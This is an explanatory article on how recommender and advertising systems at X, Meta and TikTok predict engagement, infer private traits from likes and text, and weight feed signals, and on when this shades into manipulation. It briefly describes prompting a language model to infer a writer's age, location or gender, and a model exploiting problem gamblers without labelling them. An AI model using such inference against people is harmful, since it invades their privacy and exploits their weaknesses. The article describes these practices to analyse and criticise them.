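# How AI systems predict behaviour and select content to shape user responses, and when this is manipulation

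## How platforms predict what people will do and choose what they see

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social feed, videos, songs, products or advertisements. Most large ones predict how likely the user is to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching each item they could show, then put the items with the best estimates at the top. The industry calls these recorded actions engagement. Amazon ran the first widely known online recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Social networks adopted the technique later, mostly in the 2010s.

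Content recommended by AI systems now accounts for much of what people see on social media. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. AI-recommended short videos from strangers have mostly replaced it. TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time on the app on the For You page, a feed assembled from predictions about what each user will want to watch next.

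### From newest first to best predicted

The first social feeds were chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user followed with the newest at the top. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* explains that this was a sensible place to start because a fresh post is more likely to interest someone than a random old one, the method is easy to build, and users can tell why they are seeing each post. But users couldn't keep up with the volume of posts. Instagram said that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

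Facebook introduced its ordering algorithm in 2009, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016). Twitter and Instagram followed in 2016, and many Twitter users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, as Fortune (2016) reported. These early feeds still showed mainly posts from accounts the user followed. TikTok largely stopped relying on followed accounts, and Meta's apps then moved in the same direction. Original posts from friends now make up fewer than 15% of the posts users see in Facebook's feed, and 5% in Instagram's.

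An algorithmic feed orders posts by predicted response and often includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. Researchers often compare it with a chronological feed, though the chronological feed is not neutral. Narayanan points out that newest-first is an algorithm too, and that it also favours people who already have a large audience.

### One opening of an app

The social network X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, so we can use it to follow, step by step, what happens when a user opens the app.

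The server first fetches her record of what she recently liked, replied to and shared, and whom she follows. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, builds up a record covering over half a million videos. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a description the company updated in June 2026, lists details as specific as the posts a user has shared in the past 180 days, whose posts she has screenshotted, and how far she is from an event's venue.

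Next the system gathers candidates, since scoring every post for every user would take far too long. X draws on two pools. The first holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. For the second, a model searches posts from the whole network using embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that represent a user or an item. The search returns posts whose embeddings fit well with the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted keywords. Typically a few hundred candidates remain. For posts in Facebook groups, the number is about 200, according to Meta's *Facebook Groups Feed AI system*.

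X's model estimates the probability that a user will take each of fifteen actions on a candidate post. The system combines these probabilities into one score, usually a weighted sum, and ranks the candidates by it. Most of the actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or looking at it for a long time, raise the score. Others, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, lower it.

Platforms then adjust the sorted list. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, for example because they use the same sound, and excludes videos by creators under 16 from the feed. The user's reactions to the resulting feed are also data, including when she watches a video to the end, blocks someone or scrolls past a post.

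A user's reactions become training data. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works at ByteDance, the company that launched TikTok. Each request carries a unique key. When a click or a like arrives, the software uses the key to find the facts about the user and the item that belonged to that request, and combines them with the reaction into one training example. Some reactions come late, as when a person buys a product days after seeing it, so the system stores the incomplete example on disk. Non-responses can outnumber responses by orders of magnitude, so the system trains on only a sample of them and then corrects the predicted odds. The whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy at every update, so every few minutes the training machines send out only the embeddings that have changed. A user's reactions can therefore change the model that ranks her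 feed during the same visit.

In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used test accounts to study how far users can deliberately steer their TikTok feeds. The feeds responded to the accounts' signals. The most effective explicit signal was marking a video "Not Interested", an option that is hard to find in the interface. But once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest in a topic, it dominated many of their feeds again.

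Some companies are merging these steps. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a single model that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them in a test at Yandex Music. More commonly, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the new generative recommenders pass hundreds of candidates to a separate ranker. These recommenders write out a code for the next item, much as a language model writes the next word. Choosing among the candidates still matters a good deal. On the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, time in the app changed by a negligible 0.01% when users were shown one such model's own top results, but rose by 0.54% when a second model picked from its candidates.

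### Who sets the goal

Feeds, advertising systems and chat assistants all run some version of this loop. They differ in who decides what counts as a good outcome.

A platform's engineers choose which user actions to predict and how much weight to give each one. Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive these design decisions. Companies ultimately want revenue and users who come back, but these goals are little help in choosing the next post because nobody can measure what one post contributed to them. Clicks and skips, however, can be recorded within seconds for every item. According to Narayanan, this is why engagement became the main target, as a proxy for goals the system can't observe when it selects a post. Users have some control through buttons such as Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less", which temporarily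 raise or lower the scores of similar posts.

Advertisers choose the goal of their advertisements, which is usually a conversion, an action such as a purchase or a sign-up. The platform then looks for people likely to take that action. X has a separate module that places advertisements among the posts, so one screen mixes items chosen for the platform's purposes with items chosen for advertisers' purposes.

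A chat assistant fits the pattern less closely. The user states the goal by asking for something, and the assistant writes an answer rather than selecting from existing items as a feed does. But the developer has usually trained the model partly on people's ratings of earlier answers, so a learned estimate of what people approve of also shapes the reply, and the user did not choose that part of the goal. If the developer also wants long conversations or paid subscriptions, the assistant may serve two goals that usually agree but sometimes conflict.

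### Predicting, causing and changing

People often say that a platform "influences behaviour", which can mean any of three different things. An invented example about an advertisement for running shoes shows how they differ.

Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 people who see the advertisement buy the shoes within a week. A model that gives each viewer an 8% chance of buying has predicted well. But if 70 of every 1,000 similar people who never see the advertisement also buy the shoes in that time, it caused only 10 of the 80 purchases. The difference that showing an item makes to the probability of an action is called its uplift, which here is one percentage point. A system can predict purchases very accurately while causing almost none of them, by finding people who were already about to buy.

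A system can go further and change what people want. Suppose that six months later, the people who saw the advertisement have become keener on running and respond more strongly than the others to the same new offer. This is a preference shift, caused by what the system showed them, and it cannot show up in the first week's sales figures.

A platform's ordinary records mix people's preferences with the effects of its own ranking. If someone engages with the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, part of the reason is that people pay more attention to posts near the top, so the ranking helped produce the clicks that the next model learns from. The records also show little about what else the person might have liked. Chen and colleagues point out that the log holds only one next item per user, and that the form of training they studied treats all the other candidates as wrong, including items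 that similar users go on to choose.

A person's feed can change even when their tastes haven't. The TikTok test accounts' feeds changed because the system revised its estimate of their interests in response to their signals, though no one's tastes had changed. With a real user, the system's estimate and the person's tastes may change together. Platforms show people some unfamiliar material to find out whether they like it, and Narayanan notes that this may also lead them to acquire new interests. Most people would consider some of those interests a benefit.

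The systems are also poor at predicting what one person will do with one post. In 2023 Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a given recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are effective in aggregate because a small advantage in prediction adds up over billions of choices.

### What manipulation means here

As a working definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. Whether an influence is manipulative therefore depends on how it works, not on how large its effect is.

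Suppose a company wants a user to keep her paid subscription to its app. It informs her if it tells her the price and the renewal date. It tries to persuade her if it argues that she has used the service every day and would pay more elsewhere, an argument she can check and reject. It nudges her if it preselects the yearly plan but leaves the monthly one in plain view, one tap away, which makes her more likely to choose the yearly plan without removing any option. It manipulates her if it shows a countdown to a discount deadline that doesn't exist, because it hurries her decision by giving her a false belief. Philosophers disagree about where nudging ends and manipulation begins.

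Prediction alone doesn't determine whether a platform is manipulating its users. Critics worry about the kind of evidence the predictions are based on. A swipe or a pause takes no thought, and Narayanan argues that systems trained on such signals favour quick, automatic reactions over considered ones. His example is a user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the speaker doesn't look like her idea of a doctor, then lingers on an angry video and later regrets watching it. If asked what she wants to see, she might state the opposite preference. Showing her more angry videos could exploit a weakness in her judgement even if the platform doesn't deceive her and no one at the company intended it.

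### How to read the experiments

Records of behaviour can show what predicts an action without showing what causes it, so the best evidence about causes comes from experiments. Researchers randomly assign people either to a group that gets a new feed, message or design or to a control group that doesn't. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, measured or not, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. Platforms constantly run these experiments, which they call A/B tests.

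Results can be reported in percentage points or as a relative change. If 40% of the control group vote and 42% of the treated group do, the effect is 2 percentage points, or a 5% relative increase, because 2 is 5% of 40. The relative figure sounds more impressive. In Yandex's test, its new model raised the number of active users by 1.41%. This is a relative increase, so a service with a million active users would gain 14,100.

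Attitudes and moods have no natural unit, so researchers often express effects on them in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how much people differ on the outcome. If people rate their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile, a change too small to notice in a friend. An effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. Small effects may still matter when a platform reaches a billion people, but only if they are real and last. Because two groups will always differ a little by chance, researchers report a range of plausible values around the estimate, usually a 95% confidence interval. When the range includes zero, the experiment has not established an effect, but there may still be one, particularly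 if the range is wide.

The length of a test also matters. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year, so a test lasting a few weeks would have given the wrong answer. Comparing two groups also works only if the treatment of one doesn't affect the other, which is doubtful for anything that spreads through a whole society. Narayanan cites evidence that American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. If a feed has that effect, people in the control group read the harsher posts too, so comparing the groups won't reveal it.

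## Predicting a person's next action from past behaviour

Every ranking score depends on a model that uses a record of a person's past actions to estimate the probability that she will take a particular action next. The models that choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram are a good example because Meta has published detailed descriptions of them.

### From a list of events to a probability

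Meta's engineers used to summarise each person's past by hand. Examples include the advertisements a person clicked in the last N days and the Facebook pages they visited in the past M days, with a count for each page (Meta, 2024). The system relied on thousands of these summaries, which discarded the order of events. Two people could therefore have the same counts even if one looked at tents for a week and then bought one, while the other bought a tent last year and has spent this week looking at tents. The first probably has little use for another tent advertisement, but the second may be about to buy again.

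The newer models take the events themselves as input. Each event is a record containing the time, the type of action, the item, the part of the app where it happened and sometimes a description of the content. *LLaTTE*, a paper from Meta (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used sequences of 500 to 5,000 events per person.

A neural network calculates with numbers, so the model turns each event into a list of numbers called an embedding. It has a learned list for each attribute of the event, compresses these lists into one, and adds a code for the time. The numbers are meaningless at first, but training adjusts them until they help to predict behaviour, and items that attract similar people tend to end up with similar numbers. Language models represent words in the same way, but Meta's system has a far larger vocabulary, covering millions of entities.

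The model then weights past events by their relevance to the advertisement it is scoring, using a calculation called attention. Suppose the advertisement is for trail-running shoes, and the person bought running socks yesterday, watched a marathon video last week and clicked on a sofa last month. The model compares the embedding of each event with that of the advertisement and gives the three events relevance scores of, say, 2, 1 and 0. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted average of the event embeddings summarises the person's past behaviour, with the most emphasis on the events most relevant to the shoes. An advertisement for a sofa would produce different weights and a different summary.

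Real models repeat this calculation many times, in parallel and in successive layers. Xiong and colleagues examined histories of up to 1,600 events and found that the model spread a good part of its attention over the older ones.

The last layers combine the summary with other facts, such as the person's age and location, the device, the time and the format of the advertisement. They return a probability for each action, including a click and a conversion. Meta uses these probabilities to rank the advertisements and to set prices in the auction for advertising space.

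### Scoring the predictions

To train the model, engineers need a number that measures how wrong each prediction was. The usual choice is log loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability, y is 1 if the person took the action and 0 if she didn't, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a click and the person clicks, the loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. If she doesn't click, it is −ln 0.98, or 0.02. The loss is therefore much larger for a confident mistake than for a confident correct prediction.

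Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement and 20 click. The table compares three invented models. Its last column gives normalised entropy, the measure Meta uses, which divides a model's average loss by the average loss from predicting the overall click rate for everyone.

| Prediction | Average log loss | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0.149 | 1.52 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.098 | 1.00 |
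| 6% for 200 people, of whom 12 click, and 1% for the other 800, of whom 8 click | 0.090 | 0.92 |

The first model does badly because it predicts five times too many clicks. The second predicts the right total but doesn't distinguish between people. The third distinguishes people who are more likely to click from those who are less likely, which a ranking system needs to do. The formula doesn't take into account why a person clicked or whether they were glad afterwards.

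Training adjusts the model's numbers slightly after each batch of examples to lower the loss. A typical run in Xiong and colleagues' experiments used 30 billion examples from real traffic. Improvements at this stage look tiny because they are measured against a model that is already strong. At Meta, a 0.02% reduction in normalised entropy is statistically significant and large enough to affect revenue measurably.

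Meta continuously trains its largest advertising model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), on new data because new advertisements keep arriving and people's interests change. GEM learns from what people do with ordinary posts as well as advertisements, and it can use their activity in one app to predict what they will do in another. GEM has trillions of embedding parameters, according to Meta, and the computing used to train it grew fourfold in 12 months.

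Running a model of that size for every request would take a lot of computing power, so Meta mostly uses GEM to train hundreds of smaller models, which learn partly by imitating its predictions. Those predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model is trained on them, so Meta corrects them with a component trained on the most recent outcomes. The company also wants to update some models almost instantly by changing their parameters while they run.

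### A slow model and a fast one

Meta's system has to rank thousands of advertisements within a few hundred milliseconds, and it handles trillions of requests a day. It can't process thousands of past events for each advertisement in that time, so Meta does most of the processing in advance.

An offline model processes thousands of events from a person's history and compresses them into a stored embedding of 2,048 numbers. The model runs again when the person does something especially informative, usually a conversion. When the person opens the app, a much smaller online model combines the stored embedding with their recent events, about 400 of each kind, and with each candidate advertisement. The offline model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the sequence as the online model, yet Xiong and colleagues measured no added delay for the user.

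The drawback of this split is that the offline model has to write its summary without information about which advertisements will compete for the person's attention next week. The summary is therefore general, and may omit a detail that would matter only for trail-running shoes. In one comparison, a better offline model improved its own predictions by 0.14% but the online ranker's by only 0.07%. Xiong and colleagues consider carrying over half the gain a good result, because systems of this kind usually carry over only 25% to 30%.

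Meta has since found a way to run larger models when a request arrives. Its Adaptive Ranking Model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, processes a person's long history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate advertisement, whereas earlier models repeated much of the work for each one. It also routes different requests to models of different complexity. According to Meta, the model has on the order of a trillion parameters and returns results in about 100 milliseconds.

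The choice of which events to include also affects how well a model predicts. Xiong and colleagues filled histories of 1,000 events with different mixtures of advertisement views and conversions. An even split gave the best predictions. Using only conversions raised normalised entropy by 0.105%, and using only views raised it by 0.15%. A conversion reveals more about a person than a view does, but conversions are so rare that a list of 1,000 stretches far into the past, when the person may have wanted other things. Views are more plentiful and recent. A mixture of 200 views and 800 conversions did almost as well as the even split, so including both kinds of event seems to matter more than the exact proportions.

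Using a longer history isn't always worthwhile, because long histories take a lot of computation to process and are full of noise. *DynamiX*, another Meta paper (Roychowdhury, Holeman and colleagues, 2025), used the relationship between conversions and the time people spent looking at things to decide which events to remove and which to strengthen.

Each tenfold increase in computing power improves the predictions by the same amount, a log-linear relationship. For the offline model, that amount was roughly 0.1% of normalised entropy, so the second such improvement takes ten times as much added computing as the first. The gain also depends on the quality of the information. Making the model four times as deep improved its predictions by 0.07% when events carried only identification numbers, and by 0.12% when they also carried embeddings of the content, produced partly by language models. Meta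 reported in August 2026 that the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

### What Meta's gains measure

In the same August 2026 account, Meta credited its sequence models and broader improvements with 6% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more conversions on Facebook and 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook. Xiong and colleagues had earlier reported that, in several large A/B tests, the two-stage design reduced normalised entropy by only about 0.25% but raised conversions in Facebook's feed and short videos by 4.3%, which they valued at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

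The August figures are cumulative, and some of them may not have been new. The trade publication PPC Land had already quoted Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, reporting an identical 3.5% rise in Facebook clicks for the last quarter of 2025. In July 2026, it quoted her reporting much larger increases on Facebook, of 8.3% in clicks and 15.7% in conversions, for an overlapping set of changes. The two announcements probably cover different periods or different combinations of models. Adding these percentages together would be a mistake, because Meta's August account gives no baseline, test length or margin of error to confirm this.

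They are also relative changes, so a 6% gain turns 100 purchases into 106.

A more serious problem is that the figures compare one way of choosing advertisements with another, not seeing an advertisement with seeing none. They therefore don't measure uplift, and some of the extra buyers may have been about to buy anyway, like most of the shoe buyers in the earlier example. The figures also don't measure whether buyers were pleased with what they bought.

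### Rare events and new users

Billions of people see advertisements on Meta's apps every day, but few click and fewer buy. A model predicting whether a particular person will buy a particular product may therefore have no past purchase to learn from. It has to use data on similar people and similar products, so its accuracy depends on how similar they are.

Text and images can help a system predict responses to items with little behavioural data. In July 2026, Meta (2026) described research in which language models process the text and images of advertisements and products so that the system can connect a rarely bought item with similar ones. The same approach works for a new advertisement that nobody has clicked on yet, which partly solves what engineers call the cold-start problem.

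A new user's actions are harder to predict because the model has no record of her past behaviour. At first it can use her age, location and device, which she shares with many other people. Her first clicks and pauses then begin to distinguish her from them.

Even with a long history of behaviour, a model still predicts a group more accurately than it predicts one person. The third model in the table gave each of 200 people a 6% chance of clicking, which was accurate for the group because 12 of them clicked. But the best guess for any one of them was still that they wouldn't click.

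### Traits from Facebook likes

The same records can also predict things people never chose to reveal about themselves. The best-known demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It compared the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers with their profiles and their results from an app that offered personality tests.

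The method was simple by today's standards. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked. They compressed each row into at most 100 numbers, an early relative of the embeddings described above, and fitted a standard regression to predict each trait. They tested each prediction on people left out of the fitting.

The model distinguished African American from white users in 95% of cases, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and gay from straight men in 88%. It was least accurate, at 60%, in predicting whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21. Even a single like carried some information, and each additional like added less than the one before.

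These percentages come from a test in which the model is given one person from each group and must identify which is which, so guessing would score 50%. Picking gay men out of a whole population is much harder, because only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled gay. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men, which is about what a score of 88% allows. Among 1,000 men, the model would correctly flag 34 of the 43 who are gay, but also 191 who are straight, so about 85% of the men it flagged would be straight. A company could still use that list to find a group with a far higher proportion of gay men than average. A government or employer that treated the list as fact would be wrong about most of the people on it, and Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could endanger someone's freedom or life.

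Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.40 for extraversion, but only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. A correlation of 0.40 means that the likes account for 16% of the variation between people, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes. The typical error would then be only about 8% smaller than if the model had predicted the average score for everyone. The predictions were limited partly by the questionnaires themselves. People who took the openness test twice had scores that correlated at only 0.50, so the likes were almost as informative as a second test. A later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found similar correlations for five major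 traits, between 0.29 and 0.40.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou et al., 2015) compared a model that predicts personality from Facebook likes with people who knew the volunteers being judged. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-question personality test. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the judgements of Facebook friends at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user then had about 227 likes.

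The study shows that a cheap, automatic judgement can match an acquaintance's on this task, and a company can make such judgements about millions of people at once. It doesn't show that computers know us better than our friends do, as headlines have claimed. The model had to reproduce people's answers about themselves, which is a narrow part of knowing someone. The friends answered only ten questions each and, unlike the model, hadn't trained on thousands of other people's results.

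### Traits from ordinary text

These studies needed tens of thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew, but a language model removes that requirement. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes an attack in which someone places a person's writing between two pieces of instruction and asks an existing model to infer the writer's age, location, gender or other attributes.

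Deleting names and addresses offers limited protection. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that tools for removing personal details worked poorly on indirect clues, such as a mention of a landmark that exists in only one city. The paper also points out that people reveal more than they intend when talking to chatbots, partly because chatbots seem human.

Older, simpler methods can pick up some of the same signals. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used fairly simple models to infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. The comments came from users who had disclosed those attributes themselves, and who may write differently from people who keep them private. According to *From Beats to Breaches* (2026), public playlists can also indirectly reveal private traits.

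This research tests what a model can infer when someone deliberately prompts it to, not how often a chat assistant uses such guesses in ordinary replies. But an assistant that remembers months of conversation has far more information about a person than a list of likes provides.

### Traits that nobody names

A system can use a trait without identifying it. Kosinski and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group or cause. The predictions came mostly from likes of popular but weakly informative things, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, although the two have no obvious connection.

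An advertising model can use such patterns without first estimating a trait. Suppose some people on a platform have a gambling problem. They open the app late at night, look at loan offers and return repeatedly to betting videos. If people with this pattern often click on casino advertisements, a model trained to lower its log loss will learn to predict those clicks, and the ranker will show them more casino advertisements. The system has no label for the gambling problem, only a pattern spread across the 2,048 numbers of an embedding, and the engineers may never learn that the model has detected it.

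A model can still use a trait in its predictions after that trait is removed from the targeting options. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) notes that Facebook still let advertisers explicitly target people by gender but not by political or sexual orientation, though a model could learn both orientations implicitly while optimising an advertisement. Deleting a few revealing likes can also leave a trait predictable, because many other records carry part of the same information.

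It also makes the practice hard to detect. To find out whether a model was exploiting problem gamblers, an investigator would need to identify them and compare the advertisements they saw with those shown to similar users without the problem. The platform may not have a list of problem gamblers, and compiling one would create its own privacy risk.

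## Ranking a feed by predicted engagement

A platform's engineers rank posts by combining separate predictions about likes, replies and blocks, so they have to decide how much a reply should count compared with a like. That decision can change what millions of people read even if their tastes stay the same. It is easiest to study on X, because the company has published both its formula and its weights.

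### How X calculates a score

X released the code for its current "For You" feed in January 2026 and updated it in May. X uses two neural networks to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One turns the user's characteristics and recent activity into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into an embedding of the same length. The system then calculates the dot product of the two embeddings by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results.

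Suppose a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a cycling post's is (0.8, 0.2) and a baking post's is (0.1, 0.9). The cycling post scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the baking post scores 0.18, so the cycling post is more likely to become a candidate.

X makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants, adapted from the language model Grok-1. At this stage, each post's score doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch, so X can reuse it. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, someone who refreshes the feed within three minutes may get more posts from the pool X has already scored.

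The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and each w is a weight set by X. The weights for blocking, muting and reporting are negative.

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Post A is a friend's photo of her new bicycle, and post B is a stranger's insulting remark about cyclists. A like has a weight of 1 and a block has a weight of −50.

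| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(block) | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the bicycle | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| B, the insult | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

With a reply weight of 10, post B gets 0.05 from likes, 0.50 from replies and −0.10 from blocks, which puts it well ahead. Lowering the reply weight to 1 reduces its score to zero and puts the bicycle post ahead. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 3.75.

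Nobody at this imaginary company decided to promote insults. An engineer may have raised the reply weight because replies seemed to be a sign of good conversation, but the formula adds the same amount for an angry reply as for a friendly one. The penalty for blocks doesn't correct this, because the user is 25 times as likely to reply to the insult as to block its author.

Facebook made a change of this kind in January 2018, when it announced that it would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents showing that a like earned one point, a reaction emoji five and a substantial comment 30. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. The Washington Post reported that in 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry emoji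 to zero. The documents show that people inside the company saw the problem in the worked example happening on their own platform, but without an experiment they can't establish how much of the outrage came from the new weights.

### The weights X has published

Twitter (now X) published its weights in 2023. Narayanan wrote in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had done so before. Twitter kept the weights in a file separate from the code because it adjusted them often, and the file had already changed once by the time he wrote.

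The January 2026 release contained no trained model and, as PPC Land pointed out, no weights. The May update added a small trained model that outsiders can run, but still no weights. Any exact weights quoted for the new system in the first half of 2026 therefore came from the old file or from guesswork. X published the current weights in August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

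The table compares the 2023 weights, as listed by PostEverywhere, with the August 2026 weights reported by Social Media Today.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | none | 4 |
| Copy the post's link | none | 20 |
| Mark "not interested" | −74 for negative feedback in general | −43 |
| Mute the author | same | −59 |
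| Block the author | same | −31 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 formula also gave 75 points for a reply that the post's author then responded to.

The formula multiplies its weights by the predicted probabilities of likes and reports, not by the number a post has received. Readers soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that the weight on reports has to be large to affect the ranking because reports are so rare.

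Under the August weights, the bicycle photo would score 0.10 and the insult 0.21. If the model also predicted a one-in-2,000 chance that the user would report the insult, the insult's score would fall by 0.117, putting it behind the photo. The ranking can therefore depend on whether the model can tell a one-in-2,000 chance from one near zero, which is hard to learn from so few reports.

In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter didn't seem to predict whether a user would pause on a post, a signal he distrusts. The August 2026 code does predict how many seconds a user will spend looking at a post. It makes about sixty predictions per post, compared with the fifteen listed in May. Each predicted second has a weight of 0.004. Taken at face value, this means ten seconds add as much to the score as an 8% chance of a like, so the effect may not be small.

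X adjusts the scores after adding them up. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and of the third by 0.4375, and the multiplier never falls below 0.25. It also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers, and of replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, by 0.75. X can move one post from a small account that few people have seen up to around fifteenth place as a test. If a post's expected penalties outweigh its expected benefits, X places it below all the others. X then selects 50 posts, checks them for rule violations, and shows about 35.

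Outsiders can't confirm that the live service uses exactly this code. Even if it does, the code only shows how X combines the predictions, and a person's feed depends mostly on the predictions themselves. For this reason, Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, argues that the January release was less transparent than it looked. The system no longer needs a line of code to favour angry or right-wing posts if the model has learned that such posts get reactions. This is his expert opinion on the code, and testing it requires looking at the feeds people receive.

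### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran such a test in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, while covering the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

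Participants then rated all the tweets, usually about twenty, in random order and without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see similar tweets. If the tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other political side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

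The comparison with the newest tweets accounts for users' own choices, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any system. Both lists came from the same user at the same time, so a difference between them has to come from how Twitter selected and ordered tweets.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest tweets (SD) |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
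| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in the anger that authors expressed was 0.75 SD. The researchers had published their hypotheses in advance, and only one failed. They had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies keep the algorithms that bring users back. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results were broadly similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in place of the participants.

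The last two rows bear most directly on manipulation. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the newest-first feed. But when asked about each tweet, people liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better overall, and they liked its political choices less. So the extra time can't simply be a sign that Twitter was giving people the political tweets they wanted. Some of it may have come from reactions that they would not endorse on reflection. However, a survey answer isn't always a better guide to what someone wants than their behaviour, since people may tell a researcher that they want less conflict and still enjoy an argument.

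Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, then made a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were happier than those in Twitter's feed, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

But it achieved this mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by Twitter's feed. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make their feed more comfortable while it still attacks their opponents. When several tweets had the same rating, choosing those without hostility towards the other side greatly reduced hostile content without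 showing people more from their own side. A platform would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, and might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past most of them. The audit measured immediate reactions, so it can't establish whether people's attitudes changed permanently. It also can't show how much of the difference came from any single weight, such as the one for replies, because it compared whole feeds.

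### Replies and ragebait since 2023

X has since replaced the system that the audit describes. The new system uses a new model, predicts more actions and gives replies less weight, so the figures above are not estimates for today's feed. A later study found a related problem, but its data, from September and October 2024, also predate the published 2026 code.

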